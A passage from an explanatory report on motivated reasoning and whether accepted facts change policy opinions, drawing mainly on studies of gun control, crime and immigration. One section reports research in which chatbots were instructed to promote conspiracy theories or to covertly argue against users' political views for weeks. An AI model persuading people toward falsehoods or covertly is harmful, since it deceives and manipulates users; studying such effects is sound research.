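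The simpler finding, that people read a table more accurately when they like what it shows, has held up. The claim that this bias grows with numeracy is probably wrong, or true only in special conditions. So in the waiting-period example, if the man is good with numbers, the friend has no strong reason to expect a less fair hearing, and the man may well understand the studies better.

### Corrections that backfire

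People who judge unwelcome evidence by a stricter standard should change their beliefs more slowly, but still in the direction the evidence supports. In the invented example at the start of this section, an opponent who read only the unwelcome study and discounted it would still move from 0.30 to 0.39. The *backfire effect* is the stronger claim that correcting a false belief can make people hold it more firmly.

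*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made the idea famous by reporting that some corrections of political falsehoods strengthened belief in those falsehoods among the people most inclined to accept them. In the best-known case, conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the American invasion became more likely to believe the claim. One proposed explanation was that people who argue against a correction think of so many objections that they become more convinced of their original view. If this happened often, fact-checkers would be harming the people they most wanted to reach.

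The backfire effect doesn't seem to happen often. Wood and Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for it across a wide range of political topics and found almost no sign of it. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, describe it as very rare in the later research. They also cite a meta-analysis, pooling the results of many studies, in which corrections reduced belief in false claims moderately on average but worked less well for political claims.

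Taber and Lodge's results suggested that hearing the other side can also make people's policy opinions more extreme, which researchers often call a boomerang effect. In three experiments, Guess and Coppock found that people's opinions on contentious issues did not become more extreme after they read information against their views. Guess and Coppock concluded that boomerang effects "are the exception, not the rule."

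In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) tried to create conditions in which a boomerang effect should appear. They asked about two thirds of their 958 American participants to read political articles from the other side every other day for twelve days. Liberals read right-wing sites such as Breitbart, and conservatives read left-wing sites such as Mother Jones. Participants had to submit a link to each article and write a short reaction to it, so they could not use most of the usual ways of avoiding unwelcome material.

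Participants' opinions did not become more extreme on any of five subjects, including gun control, even among those with strong political identities. Hostility towards people with opposing views rose slightly on some issues, but these increases were no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made.

One exception is an experiment by Bail and colleagues, described by Casas and colleagues, in which Twitter users spent a month following an automated account that sent them 24 messages a day from political figures on the other side. Conservatives' views became more extreme, while liberals' did not. But a month of these messages is very different from a friend explaining some studies, and perhaps people react more to the politicians than to what they say. The friend can be reasonably confident that going through the evidence won't strengthen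 the man's opposition.

### Automated fact-checks of a claim about guns

Most of the people resisting evidence in this report so far have opposed gun laws. Amaddio and colleagues tested a correction that supporters of those laws would dislike. In two studies from 2023, they told Americans that a fall in gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. Participants then read a correction, supposedly from an AI fact-checking system, which said that gun ownership had not changed over the period and so could not explain the fall in crime.

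Before seeing the correction, the first study's 302 participants guessed on average that such a system would be about 70% accurate, although individual guesses varied widely. Afterwards, they tended to reject the claim about Kentucky, but the more liberal and favorable to gun control they were, the more they still believed it.

In the second study, with 1,072 participants, the researchers told some people that the system was 67% accurate and others that it was 97% accurate. Belief in the claim was lower overall in the 97% group and depended less on politics. Their estimates imply that, on a belief scale from -3 to +3, the strongest supporters of gun control would score about 2.6 points higher than the strongest opponents after a correction from the 67% system, and about 1.7 points higher after one from the 97% system.

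Amaddio and colleagues think that a fallible system gives people an excuse to dismiss corrections they don't like. This is plausible, and Kunda's account would predict it, because "that program is wrong a third of the time" is a reasonable objection. But people with no motive to dismiss a correction should also rely more on what they already believe when the source is less accurate.

The ratings of the system itself suggest a double standard more strongly. In the first study, before the correction, people who favored gun control expected the system to be somewhat more accurate than opponents did. In the second study, after the correction, they rated it less reliable than opponents did. The comparison is imperfect because reliability ratings after the correction in the first study did not clearly differ by politics. Amaddio and colleagues also note that someone who knows more about guns than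 about the software might reasonably judge the software by its answer.

Neither study included a group that saw the claim without a correction, so the remaining political divide could be what was left of a larger one. In the researchers' earlier data, the correlation between support for gun control and belief in the false claim was 0.44 among roughly 1,500 people who had seen no correction. It was 0.34 among people who saw a correction from the 67% system, and 0.23 among those who saw one from the 97% system. The comparison is rough because these are different groups of people, but it suggests that the correction narrowed the divide without closing it.

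## When accepted facts change policy opinions and when they do not

A person may accept a correction and still keep the same policy opinion, as the man in the waiting-period example did. Researchers have studied this by telling people a fact, checking that they believe it, and then asking about policy. Policy opinions hardly changed in several large experiments, but they did change a little in one on gun control.

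### Correcting mistakes about crime

Many Americans are wrong about crime trends. Murders in New York City fell from more than 2,000 a year in the early 1990s to roughly 300, and violent crime fell across the country too. Yet in many of those years, large majorities told Gallup that crime had risen. If people support harsh sentencing because they think crime is getting worse, correcting that belief should reduce their support. *The Stability of Criminal Justice Policy Views* (Esberg, Mummolo and Westwood, 2020) tested this in six experiments with more than 11,000 people.

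In the first three, some participants read a short report on a European soccer match, while others read FBI figures showing that the homicide rate had fallen from 5.5 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 4.9 in 2015. In the two samples that matched the American population on age, race and gender, only 18% and 23% of those who read about soccer knew that the rate had fallen, compared with 73% and 66% of those who read the FBI figures. The correction worked even when politicians from the reader's own party offered competing information. It worked less well inside a news story about a particular crime, but still raised accuracy by about 28 points.

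The researchers then asked about the death penalty, trying juveniles as adults, voting rights for people with felony convictions, and mandatory minimums, which set the shortest sentence a judge may give for a crime. Almost none of these opinions changed. In the first experiment, people who saw the FBI figure were about 8 points less likely to say they planned to buy a gun, but that estimate was very imprecise and the next two experiments did not reproduce it.

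A falling homicide rate doesn't clearly favor any policy. One reader may conclude that the country no longer needs harsh sentences, and another that the sentences are working and should stay. If both reactions are common, average opinion could stay the same while many people change their minds in opposite directions. The last two experiments help to check this because they recorded each person's opinion of mandatory minimums before and after, and counted anyone who changed. The crime statistic alone raised the share of people who changed by an estimated 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from about -3 to +10. (The paper gives practically identical figures for both experiments, which may be a copying error.) So there were probably no large offsetting changes, but there could have been modest ones.

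### Senators, similar people and the other side's case

People may accept the statistic without seeing what it has to do with sentencing, so in the fourth experiment, with 1,098 people, a senator from the participant's own party explained the connection (Elizabeth Warren for Democrats, Mitch McConnell for Republicans). In one version the senator argued that falling crime reduces the need for certain tough measures. The senators also said that the United States has about 30% more prisoners than China, though its population is only 23% as large. The crime statistics again made beliefs more accurate, by about 55 points, but no policy opinion clearly changed once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons.

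In the fifth experiment, the researchers told some participants, falsely, that most people of their own race, gender and party disagreed with them about mandatory minimums. This had no detectable effect by itself. When participants also saw the crime statistic, the share who changed their opinion was 6.4 percentage points higher than in the control group, which received no information. This is weak evidence, because the uncertainty range runs from 0.2 to 12.6 points, the combination was not clearly more effective than either part alone, and the effect was not significant when the researchers measured how far opinions moved instead of whether they moved.

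The sixth experiment produced the largest change. Participants wrote a short argument to persuade someone else of the side they themselves disagreed with, and they had a chance of winning $20 if their argument was good. Their answers averaged about 42 words, and some people refused to argue against their own views. Even counting those who refused, the share of people who changed their opinion was 13.8 percentage points higher than in the control group. Adding the crime statistic did not change this estimate.

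About 36% of the people assigned to write ended up closer to the view they had argued for, while half did not change their position and 14% moved further away from that view. The writing can't have caused all of that 36%, since some people in the control group also answered differently the second time. People who reconsidered mandatory minimums also did not reliably reconsider related issues such as the death penalty.

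Esberg and colleagues conclude that factual knowledge of this kind is "largely irrelevant" to policy opinions. That may be right for the homicide rate and the size of the prison population, but these are only two facts, and neither is about the effects of mandatory minimums. The results of the writing task suggest that many people could think of decent arguments against their own position but had not given them much weight. The task made people search for those arguments, which may be why writing a few sentences changed their opinions more than reading an FBI statistic did.

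### Immigration, civics and votes

The crime results are not unusual. Non-Hispanic Americans tend to overestimate how much of the population is foreign-born. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments over 11 years in which giving people the right number made little difference to how they felt about immigrants. A later working paper, *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, counts one exception among the information experiments it reviews and describes most of the others as having muted effects.

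Esberg and colleagues describe several more studies in which correct information did not shift opinions. Lawrence and Sides gave people correct figures on the country's racial makeup, incomes, education, unemployment and poverty, but their opinions of affirmative action and aid to the poor did not change. Green and colleagues studied a high school civics curriculum that emphasized constitutional rights. Students learned more about those rights but did not become more supportive of civil liberties.

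Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that correct information about crime trends made people's beliefs more accurate but had little effect on which candidate they chose. This is weaker evidence about policy opinions than the other studies provide, because a vote depends on many other things. For example, someone can learn that a candidate is wrong about crime and still vote for that candidate because of their views on taxes.

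### Paying people to learn both sides' facts

The best evidence that facts can move opinions about guns comes from Stagnaro and Amsalem (2025), in *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*. In September 2021 they recruited 1,011 Americans who identified with or leaned towards one of the two main parties. Half studied many facts about gun control, some favorable to each side, and the other half studied facts on a neutral subject. Both groups earned a few dollars for remembering what they had read, and 87% of participants returned for a second survey a month later.

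People learned facts they would presumably have preferred not to hear. Stagnaro and Amsalem report in their supplementary analyses that, among the large majority who showed no sign of looking up answers, supporters of gun control improved by about 22 percentage points on facts that favored their opponents, and hardly at all on facts that favored their own side. Opponents of gun control in this group improved by about 25 points on facts that favored it and 16 points on facts that counted against it.

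The researchers then measured how far people had moved towards the side they did not start on. They used three questions, each with seven possible answers. These are the estimates for people who completed the training, in scale points, with 95% margins:

| Question | Right after the training | A month later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do you support increasing gun control? | 0.15 (-0.02 to 0.32) | 0.27 (0.07 to 0.47) |
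| Which side does the evidence favor? | 0.36 (0.11 to 0.62) | 0.20 (-0.08 to 0.48) |
| What does the evidence imply for policy? | 0.26 (0.02 to 0.50) | 0.05 (-0.22 to 0.31) |

Only the first row is a policy opinion. The change in it was not clearly different from zero at first and was larger a month later, when people had lost about two thirds of their gain in knowledge and their judgments of the evidence had drifted back. If the facts changed opinions by changing what people thought the evidence showed, we would expect the change to be larger at first and smaller a month later. The margins in the first row overlap a lot, so the increase may be chance. Some people may also have needed time to work out what the facts meant for their own position. A further analysis found that learning unwelcome facts accounted for part of the change in the second and third rows, measured right after the training,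 but not for the change in policy opinion.

Whether opinions became more moderate also depends on how moderation is measured. When the researchers looked only at distance from the middle of the scale, the training had no clear effect on support for gun control at either time. But that measure misses some changes. Someone who moves from "somewhat oppose" to "somewhat support" has changed sides but is as far from the middle as before. The researchers had also committed to the other measure in advance. Still, the case for moderation is stronger for people's judgments of the evidence than for their opinion of the policy.

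In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer warned against concluding that people generally want to learn facts that favor the other side, since the participants had money at stake. Another first recommended against publication because paying for correct answers could give people an accuracy goal. A study that creates an accuracy goal can't show what happens when people have a directional goal.

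Stagnaro and Amsalem agreed that the payment encouraged accuracy, but replied that they had paid both groups and nobody was paid for changing an opinion. They also narrowed their claim to say that a few dollars is enough to get people to take in facts about a very divisive subject, and that the facts then affect what they think. All three reviewers were satisfied with the revised version.

The reply deals with only part of the problem, because the experiment can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of having a reason to learn them. The group that studied guns had a reason to be accurate about guns, while the control group had a reason to be accurate about another subject. A third group that read the gun facts without payment would have helped separate the two effects. In everyday life nobody pays people to study both sides, and as a third reviewer pointed out, most people don't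 choose a balanced selection of facts.

### How both sides can move and still disagree

Alexander Coppock, one of the two researchers whose experiments found boomerang effects to be rare, has argued from many survey experiments that information tends to move opposing groups in the same direction and by similar amounts, which he calls persuasion in parallel. Suppose a supporter of the waiting period stands at +2 on some scale and an opponent at -2, and both read a good study showing that the wait prevents suicides. If each moves up by 0.4, they end at +2.4 and -1.6. Both have responded to the evidence, but they are still on opposite sides and 4 points apart, so someone who looked only at the gap between them would miss the study's effect.

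In Stagnaro and Amsalem's experiment, by contrast, supporters and opponents of gun control moved towards each other. The two findings are consistent if a new fact shifts everyone's opinion by about the same amount but the two sides start out knowing different facts. Supporters learned almost nothing new from the facts that favored their side, probably because they already knew many of them, so most of what was new to them favored the other side. Opponents also learned more from the other side's facts than from their own. On this account, a balanced set of facts brings people together because each side learns different facts from it, while a single new study moves everyone the same way and leaves them as far apart as before.

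### Gun owners who want the same thing as everyone else

Facts should matter most when people share an aim and disagree only about how to achieve it. Alsan, Schwartzstein and Stantcheva (2026), in *The Universal Pursuit of Safety*, argue that gun ownership is a dispute of this kind. Both sides want safety, and "people just disagree on what will create it," Stantcheva said, as quoted in DeSmith's *Proponents of gun rights, gun control want the same thing*. The researchers surveyed more than 5,400 Americans aged 18 to 64, over half of them gun owners, and recruited them without revealing that the survey was about guns. In results that Alsan and colleagues presented in July 2025, 65% of owners said their main reason for having a gun was to protect their family, 15% said to protect themselves, and only 3% named their constitutional rights. Non-owners who might buy a gun also mostly wanted one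 for protection.

Gun owners and non-owners disagree widely about risk. Among owners, 27% were very worried that their children might use the gun to hurt themselves or others, compared with 51% of non-owners who were interested in getting a gun and 70% of non-owners who were not.

Some participants then watched a video of about 90 seconds on the risks a gun poses to its owner. It covered the higher risk of suicide in homes with guns and the legal danger if a child gets hold of one. It included the case of Jennifer and James Crumbley, a Michigan couple who received sentences of up to 15 years after their son committed a school shooting with a gun they had given him. Afterwards, both owners and non-owners worried more about legal trouble and were more supportive of safe-storage rules. Owners were also somewhat more willing to keep their guns locked up. But in the July 2025 results, the video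 did not clearly change owners' support for rules on buying guns or their willingness to own fewer guns.

Few gun owners wanted to give up guns in the first place. Alsan and colleagues found that only 7% would consider reducing the number they had, even with a non-lethal weapon as an alternative, while 63% were considering getting another. When the researchers asked what would make them stop owning guns, many could not think of anything.

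A formula from the study helps to explain why people could accept the facts in the video and keep their guns. It resembles the support model from the start of this report:

value of a gun = w × B − H

B is the protection a person expects from the gun, H is the harm and cost they expect, and w is how much protection counts relative to harm. Suppose w × B is 8 and H is 2 for one owner, so the gun is worth w × B − H = 6 to him. If the video convinces him that H is 3, the gun is still worth 5, and he has no reason to get rid of it. He has more reason to lock it up, because that reduces H. But locking it also reduces B if he wants to reach the gun quickly, and 57% of owners said they could get to theirs immediately or within seconds. This tradeoff may be why the video had only a modest effect on owners' willingness to use a lock.

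The video barely addressed B, the belief about protection that seems to matter most to owners. Other owners watched a video about the Byrna, a launcher that fires pepper rounds and is meant to stop an attacker without killing. This video did address protection, and it made owners more interested in non-lethal weapons and more willing to lock up their lethal ones, but it did not make them willing to own fewer guns. In their written answers, they could still imagine situations that called for lethal force.

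These findings have two limits. Most of the outcomes are self-reports of what people would do or support. Also, a person's reason for owning a gun may not be their reason for opposing a gun law. For example, a man may keep a pistol to protect his family but oppose a waiting period because he thinks the state has no right to impose it.

### Persuasion by chatbots

Conversations with AI chatbots can change beliefs and policy opinions more than most of the messages described so far. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially, and arguing against the conspiracy was not consistently more effective, although instructing the chatbot to use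 only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. On policy, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income with eight weeks of using a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view. The single conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations and the eight weeks by 0.034. In two experiments by Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, chatbots reduced polarization over the Ukraine war and immigration policy. The reduction in the first experiment was 20 percentage points and lasted at least a month. One conversation can therefore move policy opinions a good deal, but the conspiracy results suggest that people who change their minds are not necessarily moving toward the truth.

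### Facts about conditions and facts about the policy

The results may conflict because the researchers used different kinds of facts. The homicide rate and the number of immigrants are facts about the conditions a policy is meant to address. Whether a waiting period prevents suicides is a fact about the policy itself. A person can learn that homicides have fallen without becoming any more or less sure that a particular law saves lives.

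Esberg and colleagues noticed this pattern in earlier research. Howell and West found that telling people how much schools spend and what teachers earn changed their support for spending more on both. Sides found that information about who benefits from the estate tax changed opinions of that tax. Norris and Mullinix found that facts about wrongful imprisonment reduced support for the death penalty but did not increase support for broader police reform. That fits the polls in which death penalty supporters cared more about wrongful convictions than about deterrence. It also fits the results of the video about the costs of gun ownership, which was largely about children getting hold of guns and changed opinions about gun storage but not about rules for buying guns.

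There is at least one clear exception. Martin Gilens reported in 2001 that telling people about the crime rate significantly changed their support for spending on prisons. Esberg and colleagues used the same kind of fact, and their fourth experiment also asked about prison spending. Responses showed some signs of change when a senator spoke up, but none survived the correction for multiple comparisons. The two studies are almost twenty years apart and used different samples and wording, so it is hard to say why only one found an effect. Facts about other people's opinions can also have some influence. *Public Opinion Perceptions, Private Support, and Public Actions of US Adults* reports that support for two gun policies rose by 4% to 7% among students who learned how many gun owners favor such policies.

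To change someone's opinion on a policy, a fact may have to bear on their own reasons for holding it. N-IUSSP's *Does information change attitudes toward immigrants*, a summary by Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal of their own experiments, reports that people's attitudes towards legal immigrants improved when they learned about the characteristics of immigrants as well as their number. These are still facts about conditions, but someone who is uneasy about immigration probably cares more about who the immigrants are than about whether they make up a tenth or a quarter of the population. For the same reason, the friend in the waiting-period example did well to bring studies about suicide. The man's stated objection was that the wait would do no good, and national crime figures would not have answered it.

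### One fact or many

The experiments also differ in how much information people received. Most that found no change gave people a single number, while Stagnaro and Amsalem gave them a course of study. If a typical opinion rests on many considerations, as Lewis argued about double crux, one fact should move it only slightly, but twenty might move it noticeably.

Research on persuasion gives this idea some support. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive in conversation than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human response speed and length.

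But quantity isn't enough by itself. The civics students received a whole curriculum and did not become more supportive of civil liberties. Eight weeks of covert arguments had much less effect than one open conversation. In the writing experiment, people changed their minds without receiving any new facts. In the successful cases, people all seem to have paid attention to the subject and thought about it, whether because someone paid them, they were in a conversation about it or they had to write an argument.

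None of these experiments varied only the number of facts. The immigration package contained more facts than a single population figure, but also more relevant ones. Stagnaro and Amsalem's participants had more facts too, but many of these bore directly on the gun debate, and participants had a reason to remember them. Having more facts probably helps, but relevance explains the known results better.

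### A shift in degree or a change of side

Asking only whether people are for or against a law can miss a change in how strongly they support or oppose it, as the first section showed. But this doesn't explain the main conflict between the two sets of results. Esberg and colleagues measured policy opinions on a seven-point scale, so they could have detected such changes, and they mostly found none.

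These experiments could still have missed small changes. Stagnaro and Amsalem found an effect after a month of 0.27 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 4.5% of the scale's range. Esberg and colleagues' first experiment was too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size, at least on the question about buying a gun, where the margin of error was more than 7 percentage points either way. Their third experiment had 4,242 participants and would have been much less likely to miss one. The crime statistic therefore probably did have less effect than the gun training, and differences in measurement can't explain the whole gap.

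The distinction is more useful for judging how much a success like the gun training matters. An average movement of 0.27 would result if 27 people in 100 each moved one step towards the other side and the rest did not move. One step takes a person from "somewhat oppose" to the midpoint, so nobody would switch sides. Most of these people would vote as they had before. A shift of this size could decide a question on which many people are close to undecided. On gun control, only 85 of the 1,011 participants started at the midpoint, although the researchers had left out true independents, who are probably more common there.

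## Changing what an accepted fact means or whether it matters

A fact is more likely to change someone's opinion if it bears on their reasons for holding it. But after learning a fact, people can decide that it doesn't bear on those reasons after all. The man in the waiting-period example may have done this when he granted that the wait would prevent suicides and then said that the state has no business making a law-abiding buyer wait. An opponent of waiting periods has at least three ways to accept a fact and cancel its effect:

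| Move | The fact he accepts | What he says next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reassigning credit | Suicides fell after the state adopted a waiting period. | The new crisis hotline did that. |
| Reinterpreting the fact | The waiting period prevents 30 suicides a year. | In a state this size, 30 is next to nothing. |
| Calling the question moral | The waiting period prevents suicides. | This is about rights, and no statistic can settle that. |

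In the model from the first section, reassigning credit for a fall in suicides keeps p low, because a fall with another cause is no evidence that the law worked. Reinterpreting the fact lowers w, the weight that saving lives carries. Calling the question moral can lower w almost to zero or add to the objections in v. Supporters of the law can do the same. If suicides rose after it passed, they could blame a recession, call the rise a blip, or say that nobody should be able to buy a gun on impulse, regardless of the law's effect on suicides.

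Any of these replies could be correct. A hotline may well prevent suicides, and some effects are too small to justify a law. So researchers can't identify evasion from the reply alone. They have to find out whether people would have said the same thing if the facts had been the opposite.

### Who gets the credit

*How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan-Motivated Reasoning* (Bisgaard, 2019) provides the best evidence on credit and blame. In four experiments, one in the United States and three in Denmark, people read either good or bad news about economic growth. The samples listed in Bisgaard's dissertation, *Perceiving the Unobservable* (2016), total 3,258 people. Supporters of the governing party and supporters of the opposition changed their views of the economy in the same direction. But governing-party supporters held the government more responsible after good news than after bad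 news, and opposition supporters did the reverse.

Asking people whether the government is responsible for the economy might prompt them to defend or attack it. So in three of the experiments, Bisgaard had people say in their own words who or what was responsible. The same pattern appeared, especially in the United States, where Barack Obama was president. Democrats tended to credit him when growth was good and to name other causes when it was poor, while Republicans did the opposite.

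A person could answer this way without any wish to protect a party. Suppose gun deaths have a 0.8 chance of falling next year if a new law works and a 0.5 chance if it doesn't, and that otherwise they rise. An opponent of the law thinks there is a 20% chance that it works, and a supporter thinks there is an 80% chance. If both reason correctly from there, these are their new estimates that the law works:

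| | Before | If deaths fall | If deaths rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Supporter | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

When deaths fall, the law's opponent becomes less sure of his view but still thinks the law probably doesn't work, so he credits something else. The supporter likewise becomes less sure when deaths rise, but blames something else because he still thinks the law probably works. Similarly, a Democrat who already thought Obama managed the economy well had some reason to look for other causes when it did badly.

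Bisgaard tested this explanation by asking Americans to rate arguments about responsibility. One was that Obama was responsible "because the President can easily increase or decrease government spending." Presidents have as much power over spending in a slump as in a boom, yet Democrats rated this argument markedly higher when the economic news was good, and Republicans rated it markedly higher when the news was bad. That is hard to explain if people were judging only the argument. But a Democrat who trusted Obama's spending decisions could sincerely think they explained growth better than a slump, so the test weakens the innocent explanation without ruling it out. According to Bisgaard's summary of the published article, credible arguments about who was responsible also did little to reduce the partisan difference.

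The dissertation reports a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in monthly British surveys from 2004 to 2010. Labour was in government for almost all of that time, and its supporters were at first more positive about the economy than Conservatives were. After the run on the bank Northern Rock in September 2007, the two groups came to agree that the economy had got worse, but they increasingly disagreed about whether the British government was the biggest influence on it. Conservatives became more likely to say that it was, and Labour supporters less likely. Labour supporters had a decent case, since the crisis was international, but this view was also convenient for them.

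Bisgaard suspects that people reassign blame more as the news gets worse, because more is at stake for their party, but he thinks this needs a more direct test. Tromborg, a political scientist at Aarhus University, is more optimistic about voters. He argues that researchers can't judge how well voters assign responsibility just by asking whether they blame the government or outside forces such as the global economy.

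Correcting people about the homicide rate may have had so little effect on their opinions of criminal justice partly because they could explain the fall in murders in ways that fit those opinions. Supporters of mandatory minimums can credit long sentences, and opponents can credit better policing or an aging population.

### Whether a number is large

People can also agree on a number and disagree about whether it is large. A rise of half a percentage point in unemployment may seem negligible to supporters of the party in office and serious to its opponents. In *Same facts, different interpretations*, Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues (2007) interviewed the same Americans about the Iraq war more than once as conditions changed. Most held similar and fairly accurate beliefs about the facts, but their interpretations differed predictably by party.

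Gaines and colleagues concluded that interpretations, rather than factual beliefs, drove people's opinions of how the government was handling the war. They also found that better-informed people were more effective at using interpretations to support the views they already had. The second finding complicates the first, because if people choose an interpretation to support their opinion, the opinion is at least partly driving the interpretation. Repeated interviews help show which changed first, unless both change between interviews.

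People can accept the same fact but interpret it differently. In *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, Kim (2025) quotes an argument against gun control from Taber and Lodge's experiments. The argument is that handgun accidents killed fewer than 15 children under six, a "minuscule" number compared with all accidental deaths of young children. A supporter of gun control could accept the figure and find it intolerable. Kim points out that such a person may simply value children's lives more than the Second Amendment, without wanting to defend a party's position.

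It would be more suspicious if the same person treated a fact as important only when it was welcome. In an article quoted by Miller (2016) in *How partisans internalize "facts"*, the political scientist Ian Anson describes finding a pattern like this in many opinion polls about the stock market. Republicans and Democrats tended to agree about how the market was doing. But when its performance conflicted with their party's account of the economy, people became less likely to say that the market matters for the economy as a whole. Some of them may have had a good reason. Share prices recovered from the financial crisis well before many people's wages did, so a Republican could fairly have said during Obama's presidency that the market was a poor guide to the economy, though it is less clear why people's party should affect whether they noticed this.

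People can adopt these interpretations from their party. In May 2010, Denmark's center-right government, which had not been treating the budget deficit as a problem, proposed spending cuts to contain the public debt. Bisgaard and Rune Slothuus compared survey answers from before and after the change. Government supporters had been less worried about the deficit than opposition supporters, but the gap practically disappeared once the governing parties began describing the deficit as serious. An experiment that showed 417 Danes party messages chosen at random gave similar results. The survey asked whether the deficit was a problem, so people could change their answers without learning anything new about its size. A gun owner might come to see 30 suicides a year as a lot if politicians he trusted started to describe them that way.

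### When people say that facts can't settle the question

In Scientific American's *Why People "Fly from Facts"*, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Justin Friesen describe a parent who says that a study linked vaccines to autism. When told that the researcher lost his medical license and that later research found no link, the parent replies that parents still have a right to decide for their own children. More research on autism cannot settle whether that reply is right.

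Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015), in *The Psychological Advantage of Unfalsifiability*, tested whether people make this move more often when the facts are against them. They gave 174 American supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage one of two versions of a passage about supposed research. One version said that children raised by same-sex couples did as well as other children, and the other said that they did worse. On both sides, people who read unwelcome findings were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion, and people who read welcome findings were more likely to call it a matter of fact. Nobody read neutral findings, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from people turning to morality when the findings were unwelcome and how much came from people turning to facts when the findings were welcome.

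In another experiment, 179 Americans rated Obama's performance in five areas, such as job creation. The researchers reminded about half of them that they could check some of this against data. The reminder reduced the gap between the ratings of his supporters and his opponents by about 40%. According to Friesen, most of the reduction came from opponents softening their criticism, although supporters also toned down their praise a little. The result suggests that people make more extreme claims when they aren't thinking about whether anyone could check them.

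Both samples are small. A comparison of two groups of 87 people has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations. The 40% figure is even less certain because it compares a gap in one half of the sample with a gap in the other half. As a rough illustration, if each of the four groups had 45 people and the original gap was two standard deviations, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 10% to 70%. Neither experiment seems to have a published replication, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size, though it also needs checking.

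Friesen sees the same move in the debate over the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law. Opponents predicted that it would not reduce the number of uninsured people and that premiums would soar. When data suggested that these predictions were wrong, the journalist Jonathan Chait observed that conservative objections were becoming philosophical, for example that the government shouldn't spend other people's money on health insurance. But a public debate can change in this way even if nobody changes their reasons. Opponents who cared mainly about premiums may have gone quiet, leaving mostly people who had opposed the law on principle from the start.

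### Moral judgments that change factual beliefs

People who think an act is wrong in itself may also come to believe that it doesn't work. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, studied this with real disputes such as the death penalty and with moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to kill one person to save several others. The more immoral people considered an act in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected from it. In one study, people read essays about whether the death penalty is inherently right or wrong. The essays gave no information about its consequences, yet they changed people's beliefs about its benefits and harms.

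In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto call this process factualization: people construct factual-sounding justifications for a moral judgment. More recently, in *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery*, Clark, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reported five experiments, four of them preregistered, on how people who find a scientific claim morally wrong come to consider it factually wrong.

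This work may explain why the man in the waiting-period example first said the wait would do no good. He may have thought it was wrong to make a law-abiding buyer wait, and then found it easy to believe that the wait was also useless. After conceding the point about suicides, he could compensate by changing another factual belief, such as his estimate of how many threatened women the wait would leave unarmed. He might sincerely believe the new, higher estimate, but if he learned nothing about threatened women during the conversation, the friend could reasonably ask why it had gone up.

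### Evasion or a second good reason

The main objection to calling these moves evasive is that many people have several independent reasons for an opinion. If the man always believed both that waiting periods don't work and that they violate a right, he is entitled to rely on the second reason when he loses the argument about suicides. Some questions are also moral, and it may be good that data can't overturn every belief. Fradera (2015), in *When our beliefs are threatened by facts, we turn to unfalsifiable justifications*, notes that Friesen and colleagues make this point themselves, giving the belief that genocide is wrong as an example.

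One possible test for motivated reasoning is whether people give a reason more or less weight depending on how the facts turn out. If they think deaths matter a great deal when the evidence shows that a law fails, but little when it shows that the law works, they seem to be choosing their reasons to fit their conclusion.

The test needs care, though, because an honest person can also give different answers in the two cases. If the waiting period saves nobody, the man doesn't need to mention rights, since even a small inconvenience makes a useless law a bad one. If it saves lives, his case depends entirely on rights. He could therefore say the facts settle the question in the first case and call it a moral question in the second without changing his values. The same reasoning could explain some answers about same-sex marriage. A supporter may think that good outcomes for children answer the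 critics, but that bad outcomes would still have to be weighed against the couple's rights.

One of Friesen and colleagues' experiments on religion avoids part of this problem. In it, 117 religious people read about the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, and then rated the importance of ten reasons for believing in God. Some read that the discovery undermined religion. According to Science on Religion's *When being unfalsifiable is a good thing*, the more religious participants in this group gave higher ratings to reasons that nobody can easily test, such as that a moral life would be impossible without God. Their ratings of the testable reasons, such as scientific evidence for God, did not change. If they had simply been giving up a damaged reason, they should have lowered their ratings of the testable reasons and kept the others the same. This is better evidence of motivated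 reasoning than the marriage result, but the sample was again small, and people may reason differently about religion than about gun laws.

For gun laws, a better test would have people commit to a threshold in advance. Before showing the man any studies, a researcher could ask him for all his objections and how many lives a year the wait would have to save for him to support it. Suppose he says 20, accepts a study that puts the number at 30, and then says he would need 100. His original objection about rights can't explain the increase, because he had already considered it when he said 20. He may have thought of a new objection, so the researcher would also need a comparison group that read a study finding no effect. If opponents raised their threshold only after unwelcome results, and supporters lowered theirs only after disappointing ones, second thoughts would be a poor explanation for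 the changes. None of the experiments in this section set a threshold this way.

Some people do change their opinions when they accept a fact. In two experiments with 6,020 participants, Kim gave Democrats and Republicans information for or against the Affordable Care Act. The information concerned healthcare costs, which both parties considered equally important. Kim measured both beliefs about the law and attitudes toward it, to see whether people would accept the facts but keep their opinions. Beliefs and attitudes generally both moved in the direction of the evidence, whichever side it favored, and the parties often ended up closer together. It is probably harder to reassign credit for a law's effect on costs than for changes in the whole economy.

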